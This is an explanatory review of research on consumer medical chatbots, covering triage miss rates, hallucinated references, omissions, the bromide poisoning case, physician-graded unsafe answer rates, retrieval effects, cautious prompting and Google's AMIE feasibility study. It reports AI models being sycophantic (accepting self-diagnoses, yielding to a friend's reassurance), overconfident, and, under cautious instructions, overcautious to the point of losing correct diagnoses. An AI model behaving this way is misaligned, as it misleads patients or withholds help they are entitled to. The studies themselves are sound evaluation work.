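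Free text can also raise the score. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the multiple-choice option for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, while two Claude models scored 25 in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication.

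They also found that reassurance from a friend can change a model's advice in clear emergencies. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to the emergency department in all 8 variants without the reassurance, but in only 1 of the 8 with it. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16 variants. Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that reassurance affected only borderline cases may therefore not hold for other models.

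The replication has its own limits. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so part of the difference could come from changes in their advice rather than in how the judges scored it. The six models ran without ChatGPT Health's instructions and safeguards, and only one physician checked the rewritten messages.

Neither study shows what happens in real use, because both stop after one reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues think real users would fare worse, since the study's vignettes were complete and well organised. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that in a real conversation the patient can answer the model's questions, and the model can then change its advice. Both effects are plausible, and the studies can't show which is larger. A test with scripted answers to the models' likely questions would help, though it still wouldn't show whether a patient follows the advice.

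### Too little caution or too little knowledge

A model can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger or because it sets its threshold for hospital care too high. Yamin and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to distinguish these two causes using the Mount Sinai vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation.

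The models ranked the cases by risk well, with AUROC scores of 95 to 99%. They included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on at the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. Much of the under-triage therefore seems to come from too little caution, which is easier to fix than missing knowledge.

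This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could have been caught using GPT-5-mini's probability estimates at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers also couldn't test the product itself, because OpenAI had replaced that version and never published its instructions.

Without any instruction on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12 to 28% of other cases. These results are better than ChatGPT Health's, but they come from the same asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. When the instructions gave a ratio for weighing the two errors, the models differed in how well they followed it. The Claude models changed their advice in the right direction but by less than asked, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed its advice when it ran with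 minimal reasoning. A company that writes "prioritise safety" into its model's instructions therefore still has to check that the advice changes.

### Later tests

Other tests from 2026 mostly find fewer missed emergencies and a lot of over-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. Across all levels of urgency, 97% of their 786 mistakes were over-triage. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as one would expect if they differ mainly in how cautious they are.

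The chatbots often identified severe deterioration but did not advise emergency care because the patient had no active plan for suicide or violence. They expressed high confidence in all 23 missed cases. The messages to the chatbots were long and complete, with a median of 564 words, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a frightened person who types a single sentence.

Answer format mattered much less here. The chatbots caught 94% of emergencies with the four letters, and 96% when Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the letters and asked for one sentence of advice that included timing. A single sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that lowered the free-text scores in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

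*OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, on the Mount Sinai vignettes. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. All of the misses were in vignettes without test results, where the rate was 25%. This would be a problem for patients, who usually have only symptoms to report.

*CARE-Bench* puts same-day and emergency care in one urgent category, which avoids the gap between C and D. The 11 models it tested still varied widely. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 missed 16% of urgent cases and wrongly escalated 18% of non-urgent cases. Gemini Pro missed 45% but wrongly escalated only 3%, while GPT-5.4 Mini missed 6% and wrongly escalated 27%. The miss rates are based on 51 urgent messages, and a limit on reply length may have cut off some advice that came late in a reply.

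The models did worse when they had too little information to give triage advice. They should have requested more, but did so only 19% of the time, or 34% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. They usually recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

Health services are already adopting similar tools. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a tool that asks patients in England about their problem and prepares a summary for clinicians. Phone queues reportedly fell by 29% at the first practice, and all NHS App users are due to get the tool by April 2028. Shorter queues are a benefit, but they don't show how often the tool missed something urgent.

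### Nurses and telephone lines

A chatbot is most fairly compared with the help people could otherwise get from home, such as a telephone triage line. These services make mistakes too. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* reports a Danish study in which 24 physicians assessed recordings of 1,294 out-of-hours calls. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses using decision software and 7.3% of those taken by GPs. The nurses over-triaged 9.1% of their calls.

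Those rates can't be compared directly with the 52%, because they are shares of all calls, most of which were probably not emergencies. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and only 46% in high-risk groups. The 89% is the closest match to the chatbot tests, and it implies that telephone services handled about one in nine urgent cases unsafely.

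Telephone lines have also done badly in tests more like those for chatbots. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, people posing as patients called 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres without being detected. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and asked on average only 21% of the required questions. These cases were of low or moderate urgency, and call handlers are usually better at recognising severe ones.

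Direct comparisons between LLMs and nurses come from other settings. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* reports that an LLM matched senior physicians' urgency ratings for 90% of hospital patients, while the triage nurses matched them for 30%. But the nurses decided under time pressure, while the physicians made their ratings after a full review. The nurses' agreement was barely above chance, which probably reflects the way the comparison was made more than the nurses' ability.

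*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* compared three public LLMs with a written triage standard for cancer patients. The models recognised every urgent case but rated some milder ones, such as a single episode of vomiting, as too urgent.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that human clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage. This is plausible, because a nurse can hear that a caller is short of breath and keep asking questions until the answers make sense. But none of these studies compared a nurse with a current chatbot on the same patients at home, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

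### From a miss rate to a number of patients

The number of emergencies a chatbot misses depends on how many users bring to it, which none of these studies measured. The table uses invented values for the share of cases that are emergencies, to show how much the number missed depends on that assumption.

| Assumed share of emergencies | Emergencies per million conversations | Missed at 52% | Missed at 17% | Missed at 5.5% |
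|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 520 | 170 | 55 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,200 | 1,700 | 550 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 26,000 | 8,600 | 2,800 |

Even the 1% in the middle row may be too high. *CARE-Bench* cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. If emergencies arise only in those conversations, about 5% of them would have to be emergencies for the overall share to reach 1%.

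If 1% of conversations are emergencies, as assumed above, a million conversations include 10,000 emergencies and 990,000 non-emergencies. A chatbot with ChatGPT Health's rates would catch about 4,800 of the emergencies and send 99,000 other people to hospital. At the rates of the three newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested, it would catch 9,400 to 10,000 and send about 119,000 to 277,000 others. The newer models would therefore cause roughly 4 to 39 more unnecessary trips for each additional emergency caught.

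By the cost-ratio rule, the change is worthwhile if missing an emergency is worse than that many unnecessary trips. Most people would probably accept 4, but 39 is harder to judge when the hospital is already full. The true number is probably lower, because the false-alarm rates come from vignettes about symptoms, while people also ask about things like insurance bills, which a reasonable model wouldn't treat as emergencies.

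## False, missing and overconfident answers

A chatbot can correctly judge how urgent a problem is and still give bad advice about drugs, diet or feeding a newborn. Its answer may state something false, leave out something important, accept a mistaken assumption in the question or sound more certain than the evidence justifies. These faults often occur together, but they have different causes, so a fix for one may do little for the others.

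### How the four faults arise

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of the references behind AI-generated surgical information, attributes hallucinations to the way LLMs reproduce statistical patterns in text, which favours plausible sentences over accurate ones. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemini. Asked about breastfeeding with herpes, Gemini suggested expressing milk from the affected breast and giving it to the baby in a bottle or cup. That milk could infect the baby, and herpes is often fatal in infants.

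Invented references are the easiest hallucinations to count, because a grader can look each one up. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2's share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0%, and DeepSeek's from 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less misleading than inventing them but gives readers less to check.

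An omission is something the patient needed to know that the answer left out. Chatbots tend to answer straight away, so they often lack the facts that would show which warnings are relevant. Gemini's advice on what to do after a miscarriage covered physical care, grief, memorials and future pregnancies. It didn't mention which symptoms should send a woman to hospital, or the follow-up scan that checks for tissue left in the womb, which can cause sepsis. Readers rarely notice omissions, since everything in the answer may be true.

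Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. It probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, because people like answers that agree with them. When asked "How should I treat pregnancy sciatica?", GPT-4o offered ways to relieve the pain without questioning the self-diagnosis or mentioning that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of early labour. Sciatica may well have been the right diagnosis, but the question didn't include enough information to confirm it. A friend's reassurance can also affect a model's triage advice, which may be a related weakness.

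Overconfidence is certainty that the evidence doesn't support. A model learns its tone from its training text, so it may use the firm tone of a well-researched textbook for a claim that rests on one sentence from a stranger. When researchers asked GPT-4o how to recognise heartburn, it listed the typical signs. The physician who graded the reply objected that it falsely reassured readers that certain sensations were unlikely to come from the heart. That reassurance might lead someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

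A good answer can be confident about one thing and uncertain about another. The woman with the sore calf needs to be told firmly that someone should examine her leg today, and also that nobody can tell from a message whether she has a clot.

### The bromide case

It can be hard to establish what a chatbot did wrong, even after a patient has come to harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission, he had become more paranoid, was seeing and hearing things, and had tried to escape. His doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic.

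The man's blood test showed far too much chloride, but the reading was false because high levels of bromide can distort the standard test. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was familiar in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts.

As the man recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. Everything he found was about cutting down on sodium, so he experimented with cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after his discharge.

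The doctors never saw the conversation, but from the dates they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. According to their report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

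That repeat makes an omission likely, but it can't show what the man read. If he didn't mention food, an answer about cleaning products could have been accurate. Or the reply may have contained a warning that he ignored. The doctors argue that a medical expert would have been unlikely to suggest sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute, but the comparison is fair only if he told ChatGPT he wanted one. It is also unclear whether he would have found bromide without ChatGPT.

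Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that OpenAI responded by citing its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Someone who thinks he is asking about chemistry or nutrition may not realize those terms apply to him.

### How often physicians find faults

Draelos and colleagues measured how common such faults are in chatbots' answers to everyday questions. They collected 222 questions that ask for advice, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Ninety-one came from a Google dataset of common searches, and the researchers gathered the rest in the same way to better cover children's and women's health. In late 2024 they typed each question, with nothing added, into the public versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Fifteen physicians graded the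 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

The physicians marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write. They marked 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They marked an answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was not asking about the patient's history. Each chatbot left out a critical fact or piece of advice in 18 to 22% of its answers.

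Draelos and colleagues call their study red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, but the questions were ordinary. This makes the rates more relevant to patients than the label suggests. The main weakness is that only one physician graded the answers to each question, and physicians often disagree about such grades. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates because the same physician graded all four answers to a question.

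The chatbots mostly failed on different questions. At least one gave a problematic answer to 142 of the 222 questions (64%), but all four did so on only nine, including what to do about bleeding in pregnancy and how to stop heart palpitations. Someone who consulted a second chatbot would therefore often get a better answer, though they might not be able to tell which was better.

The researchers estimate that even a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers a month in the US. The estimate is rough because the study left out questions that ask for information rather than advice, and those questions are less likely to lead to harm. The researchers also expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, since they know the patient and can look at the records. This is plausible for a patient's own doctor, but the researchers didn't measure it.

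A second study used harder questions and produced a higher figure. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, topics where misinformation is common. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, and two experts rated the 250 answers, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

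BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's summary, explains that the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the rates. "Problematic" also covers answers that could lead someone to an ineffective treatment, not only a dangerous one. The figure of a fifth therefore applies to these chatbots' answers to leading questions on difficult subjects and shouldn't be read as the chance that a typical health answer is harmful.

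Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the rest. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They nearly always sounded certain. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. None of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references.

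In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers judged 20.1% of 1,504 answers from four versions of ChatGPT inappropriate, and only about half of those contained a hallucination. The prompts covered both clinicians' tasks, such as writing notes, and communication with patients. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers slightly more often than GPT-4 (20.4% against 16.5%), and internet access didn't lower GPT-4's rate.

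All these chatbots now have successors, and the evidence on newer chatbots comes mostly from small studies of single conditions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four newer chatbots on a wrist injury. Of 44 answers, 8 contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the flawed answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. These results are encouraging, but a chatbot has fewer chances to do serious harm when advising on a wrist injury than on a newborn with a fever, and NOHARM's tests of 2026 models still found many potentially severe errors.

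### Patients for whom the usual answer is wrong

Several of the worst answers in the study by Draelos and colleagues would have suited most people. For mucus in a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup or herbal tea, any of which can fatally disturb the balance of salts in an infant's body. To lower blood pressure, Gemini recommended foods rich in potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels in people with kidney disease. If a model doesn't ask about age or other illnesses, its advice will be least safe for the patients who differ most from the average.

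The way people write may also affect the advice they get. Draelos and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs give worse answers to questions with typing errors, and suggest that people with less education may therefore get systematically worse advice. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it, because their own study used tidy questions. *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct check, rephrasing the same question in many ways to see whether any version produces an unsafe answer.

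There is little evidence on how well current models perform in different languages. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on 60 English-language questions about diabetic nerve pain. *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions* covers a neglected group of users, but measuring a gap between languages would require the same questions, models and grading standards in each. English-language tests may therefore underestimate error rates for people who write in another language. Differences by race also remain possible because the Mount Sinai triage test was too small to rule them out.

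### Guessing instead of declining

A model can decline to answer a question when it lacks the knowledge, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers and allows models to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of all those it either answered wrongly or declined.

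In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, released only weeks before Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) listed the rise from 4% to 11% among Carbon's drawbacks. In November Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

The hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many false answers a user will see, because that also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model can answer 70 of 100 questions and guesses on half of the rest, giving 15 wrong answers. Another can answer 40 and guesses on only 5% of the rest, so it gives 3 wrong answers and declines 57 times. The second model is safer for someone who will act on whatever it says, but much less useful. Artificial Analysis gives the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would choose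 for medical advice.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience under general ability and treats HealthBench separately. AA-Omniscience results show that models of similar overall ability differ in their tendency to guess, which suggests that developers have some control over it. Because the test is not specifically medical, the results don't show which chatbot is least likely to guess about a patient's medication.

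### Why medical training may not make answers safer

Extra medical training changes more than a model's knowledge, so it may not reduce these faults. *MedRiskEval* (2025) warns that common ways of adapting a model to a specialist field can weaken the safe behaviour it learned earlier. A model may also pick up the confident tone of research papers along with the facts.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three small medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three LLM judges looked for six kinds of risky wording, including instructions to start or stop a treatment, doses, advice about urgency and unhedged claims. They rated the severity of each from 0 to 5, based on what could happen if the patient acted on it. The judges didn't consider whether the statements were true.

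Accurate statements can be dangerous too. A patient who reads a correct account of a blood thinner's bleeding risks may stop taking the drug. Doshi cites a study in which patients who interrupted such drugs had 21.6 clots or related events per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.0 otherwise.

Average risk scores for all six models were between 1.24 and 1.43, with no clear advantage for the medical models, but the kinds of risk differed. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, trained further on medical text, mentioned high-risk drugs less often than the general models but made more overconfident claims. Med42, trained on clinical instructions, gave fewer doses and showed no increase in overconfidence. When a patient asked whether a gel would have worked if she had bacterial vaginosis, the general model hedged and recommended an examination. BioMistral stated twice that the gel was not recommended for genital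 warts, which she hadn't mentioned.

Doshi also found almost no correlation (−0.065) between risky wording and factual error. However, the study measured factual error on 50 of the questions by checking whether each answer contained the claims that physicians considered essential, which is closer to measuring omission than hallucination. Answers that covered the essential facts were about as likely to contain risky wording as answers that didn't, but the result is weak evidence about answers that contained false statements.

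The evidence for increased overconfidence is also modest. The increases were about 0.2 to 0.25 points on the five-point scale, and overconfidence was one of two categories on which the judges agreed poorly. OpenBioLLM's general counterpart had a different underlying design, so medical training may not explain all the difference between them. The models studied are far smaller than those behind the main consumer chatbots. The study is a good reason to test a medical model's wording separately from its knowledge, but it can't show that medical training makes today's leading models less safe.

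### Why more documents may not help either

Retrieval gives a model documents to draw on, which should reduce guessing, but the search may return a document about a slightly different problem, and the model may then repeat the wrong answer more consistently. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a framework called SaFE-Scale, which gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm.

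The table shows averages across the models for five of the conditions. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could lead to such harm. Dangerous overconfidence is a high-risk error from a model that gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated the question. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
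|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Documents from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |

Models were more accurate with the multi-step search than with the single search, but they also made slightly more high-risk errors and showed noticeably more dangerous overconfidence, as much as they had with no documents. In the sixth condition, the researchers filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold, which raised accuracy by only half a point and made answers take 50% longer.

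Wind and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety diverge, but their figures support a weaker claim. The largest gain in accuracy came with the largest fall in high-risk errors, and wrong answers were about equally likely to be high-risk in most conditions. The two kinds of search differed by between one and two high-risk errors per model, out of 200 questions. They differed more in overconfidence, which matters because a patient who checks a wrong answer by asking again will tend to get the same one.

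A real product could not supply the clinician's explanation, because the clinician already knew the correct answer when writing it. It shows that models can use good evidence when they have it, so the difficulty is finding it. Retrieval may still help in other settings, as it appeared to in NOHARM, and Wind and colleagues did not test patients' questions or the consumer products. They also found that between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error on the 15 questions that caused the most trouble, so developers could concentrate on fixing a small number of recurring mistakes.

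### The cost of caution

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to commit to an answer without enough evidence. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tried this with Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on 300 cases, many of which had relevant details removed. Each model answered every case twice, once with an ordinary instruction to be accurate and safe, and once with an instruction to list the evidence it had and what was missing, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient.

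An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged answers that were firm despite insufficient or contradictory information. The cautious instruction cut their share from 49.3% to 24.7%. It also raised requests for missing information from 10.6% to 63.8% of cases and reduced recommendations of potentially harmful treatments from 13.2% to 3.3%.

To test whether the headings required by the cautious instruction had alone influenced the judge's ratings, Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer. The rate of unsafe answers rose to 79.8%, so the earlier ratings reflected a change in the models' behaviour and not only in the format.

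The size of the improvement is much less certain. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Three clinicians then reviewed samples of the answers without knowing which model or instruction had produced them. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. It had also flagged 64% of the ordinary answers to diagnostic cases with complete information, where a firm diagnosis may have been appropriate. The cautious instruction probably makes answers safer, but neither judge's percentages reliably estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers.

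Caution also made the models less useful. On cases with complete information and a known diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. It barely fell for GPT-5.5 but dropped by 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Unsafe answers decreased most for Claude, from 58.3% to 15.3%, while Grok's went from an already low 12.0% to 5.7%. A company would therefore have to test an instruction to be cautious on its own model, and again after each update.

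For patients, the value of a cautious answer depends on what it includes in place of a diagnosis. Saying only that there isn't enough information avoids a false statement but doesn't help the woman with the sore calf. If the answer also includes a question about recent travel and advice to have her leg examined today, she can act before she has a diagnosis. Afrasyab's cases included many questions from physicians, who can order the missing test themselves, so the study doesn't show whether such caution would help someone at home.

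## Trials in which patients talk to a model

To find out whether a model leaves patients better off, researchers have to let real patients use it and follow what happens to them. Most such trials so far have been small or have measured something other than health.

### Four stages of testing

The first stage is usually a simulated consultation, much like those used in medical school exams. Actors play patients, and specialists grade the model and a group of doctors on the same cases. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* used this format to compare AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each spread over several visits. Specialists rated AMIE's reasoning about treatment as no worse than the physicians'. This format puts no patients at risk, and using the same cases makes the comparison fair. But actors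 know which facts their script contains, and they don't have to pay for the treatment or take time off work for it.

Next, a hospital can run the model silently beside normal care, as Michigan did with its brain-scan model. This is harder with a chatbot that interviews patients. A silent chatbot can read the transcript of a nurse's phone call and produce its own advice, but it can't ask its own questions, so the test doesn't measure how well it interviews patients.

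In a feasibility study, a fairly small number of patients use the system while someone stands ready to step in. Researchers learn whether it works in a busy clinic, whether people will use it and whether it has any obvious dangers. Finally, a randomised trial randomly assigns patients to either the system or usual care, so that any later difference in health between the two groups is probably due to the system.

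Each stage has a reporting standard, a checklist of what researchers should disclose:

| Stage | Standard | Main things to report |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations and silent running | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | The model's version, its instructions, where the cases came from, and who graded the output and how |
| Supervised feasibility studies | DECIDE-AI (2022) | Who used the system, how it fitted into their work, any changes to it during the study, and errors and harms |
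| Randomised trials | CONSORT-AI (2020) | The system's version, what information it received, how people used its output, and an analysis of its errors |

A study can be weak even if its paper fully follows a reporting checklist. The checklists overlap, and a chatbot trial may need more than one. CONSORT-AI predates today's chatbots and has no specific item for the instructions given to the model. In Google's SymptomAI trial, changing only those instructions made a large difference to accuracy.

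### AMIE's interview

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a feasibility study. From April to November 2025, patients with an urgent appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic in Boston chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before the visit.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training. Its developers gave it detailed instructions and had it update notes throughout the chat, including a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, missing information and a draft plan.

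The interview had five phases. During intake, AMIE asked for basic details and the main complaint. It then took a history, choosing each question according to its current list of possible diagnoses and the gaps in its notes. For example, if a patient had a sore calf and the list included a blood clot, AMIE could ask about recent travel. In the third phase, diagnostic validation, it tried to narrow down the list, then summarised the information it had gathered and invited the patient to correct it. It then presented possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to discuss with the clinician. In the last phase, it answered further questions and checked that the patient had understood, sometimes revising its assessment.

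The healthy volunteers in the Oxford study often left something out. The summary in the third phase gives patients a chance to notice if they have done the same.

The clinic's staff sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers kept for later grading and didn't show to patients or their clinicians.

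### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started the study session and 100 finished the chat. Most of the 14 who didn't finish had technical problems or didn't follow the study's procedure.

The study left out many of the patients for whom a chatbot is riskiest. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the participants needed emergency care. The hospital's ethics board required the team to exclude anyone known to be pregnant, and the team excluded mental health complaints because it had never tested AMIE on them. Participants also had to be adults with a single main complaint and English recorded as their primary language. They had to be existing patients of the clinic, use its online portal and own a laptop, desktop or similar device, not just a phone.

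These rules probably favoured younger people. Patients over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medications to describe.

Two people got through even this screening. Their records listed an acceptable reason for the visit, but the chat revealed that one wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The researchers removed both from the study. A clinic that offered AMIE to everyone with a suitable booking would keep meeting such patients and would need a plan for them.

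The study had no control group, since every participant chatted with AMIE and then saw a clinician, so it can't show whether the chat improved the visits. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing 33 times and somewhat harmful once. Clinicians who liked the system may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

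### No safety stops, but some corrections

One of seven physicians watched each chat live on the patient's shared screen. The physicians had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm. They never had to stop a chat. After each one, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

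Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions. Two of these concerned emergencies, although clinic staff had tried to keep emergencies out of the study. In one, a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In the other, a supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. On the third occasion, a supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future.

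*The Lancet* has since published a peer-reviewed version, which Google announced in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) gives the number of patients as 98, which is consistent with the earlier 100 because both versions leave out of the analysis two patients who finished the chat but never had their appointment. One no longer had symptoms, and the other was outside Massachusetts and state law where she was didn't allow the video visit.

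The reported numbers of corrections are harder to reconcile. According to Live Well News, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The journal version may count minor additions that the earlier version left out, and "as many as" suggests that some chats could fall into two categories. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, calls the additions "frequent", but six out of 98 chats is about 6%.

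The corrections are more informative than the absence of stops for anyone considering using such a system unsupervised. Given the size of the study, six corrections are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 13%. Many of the errors would presumably be harmless, like the wrong date, but without a supervisor no one would have clarified when to seek emergency care.

### What zero events in 100 patients can rule out

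By the usual 95% standard, zero stops in 100 chats rules out true rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. If each chat has a probability p of needing a stop, the probability of 100 chats without one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is slightly less than 5% when p is 3%, but 37% when p is 1%, so a study with a true rate of 1% could easily record no stops.

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the event rate at about 3/n after n patients with no events. Researchers would therefore need about 3,000 chats without a stop to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

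The 3% limit also holds only if all 100 chats tested the same system. After the first 50, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow to reply. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of quality. But if the two versions differ in safety, each needs its own limit, which is about 6% because each was tested in only about 50 chats. Neither limit applies to patients the study excluded.

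### How good the diagnoses and plans were

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and decided on a final diagnosis. The first seven entries in AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56%).

90% is a good result for a list meant to help a clinician prepare, but a list of seven would be less useful to a patient reading it alone.

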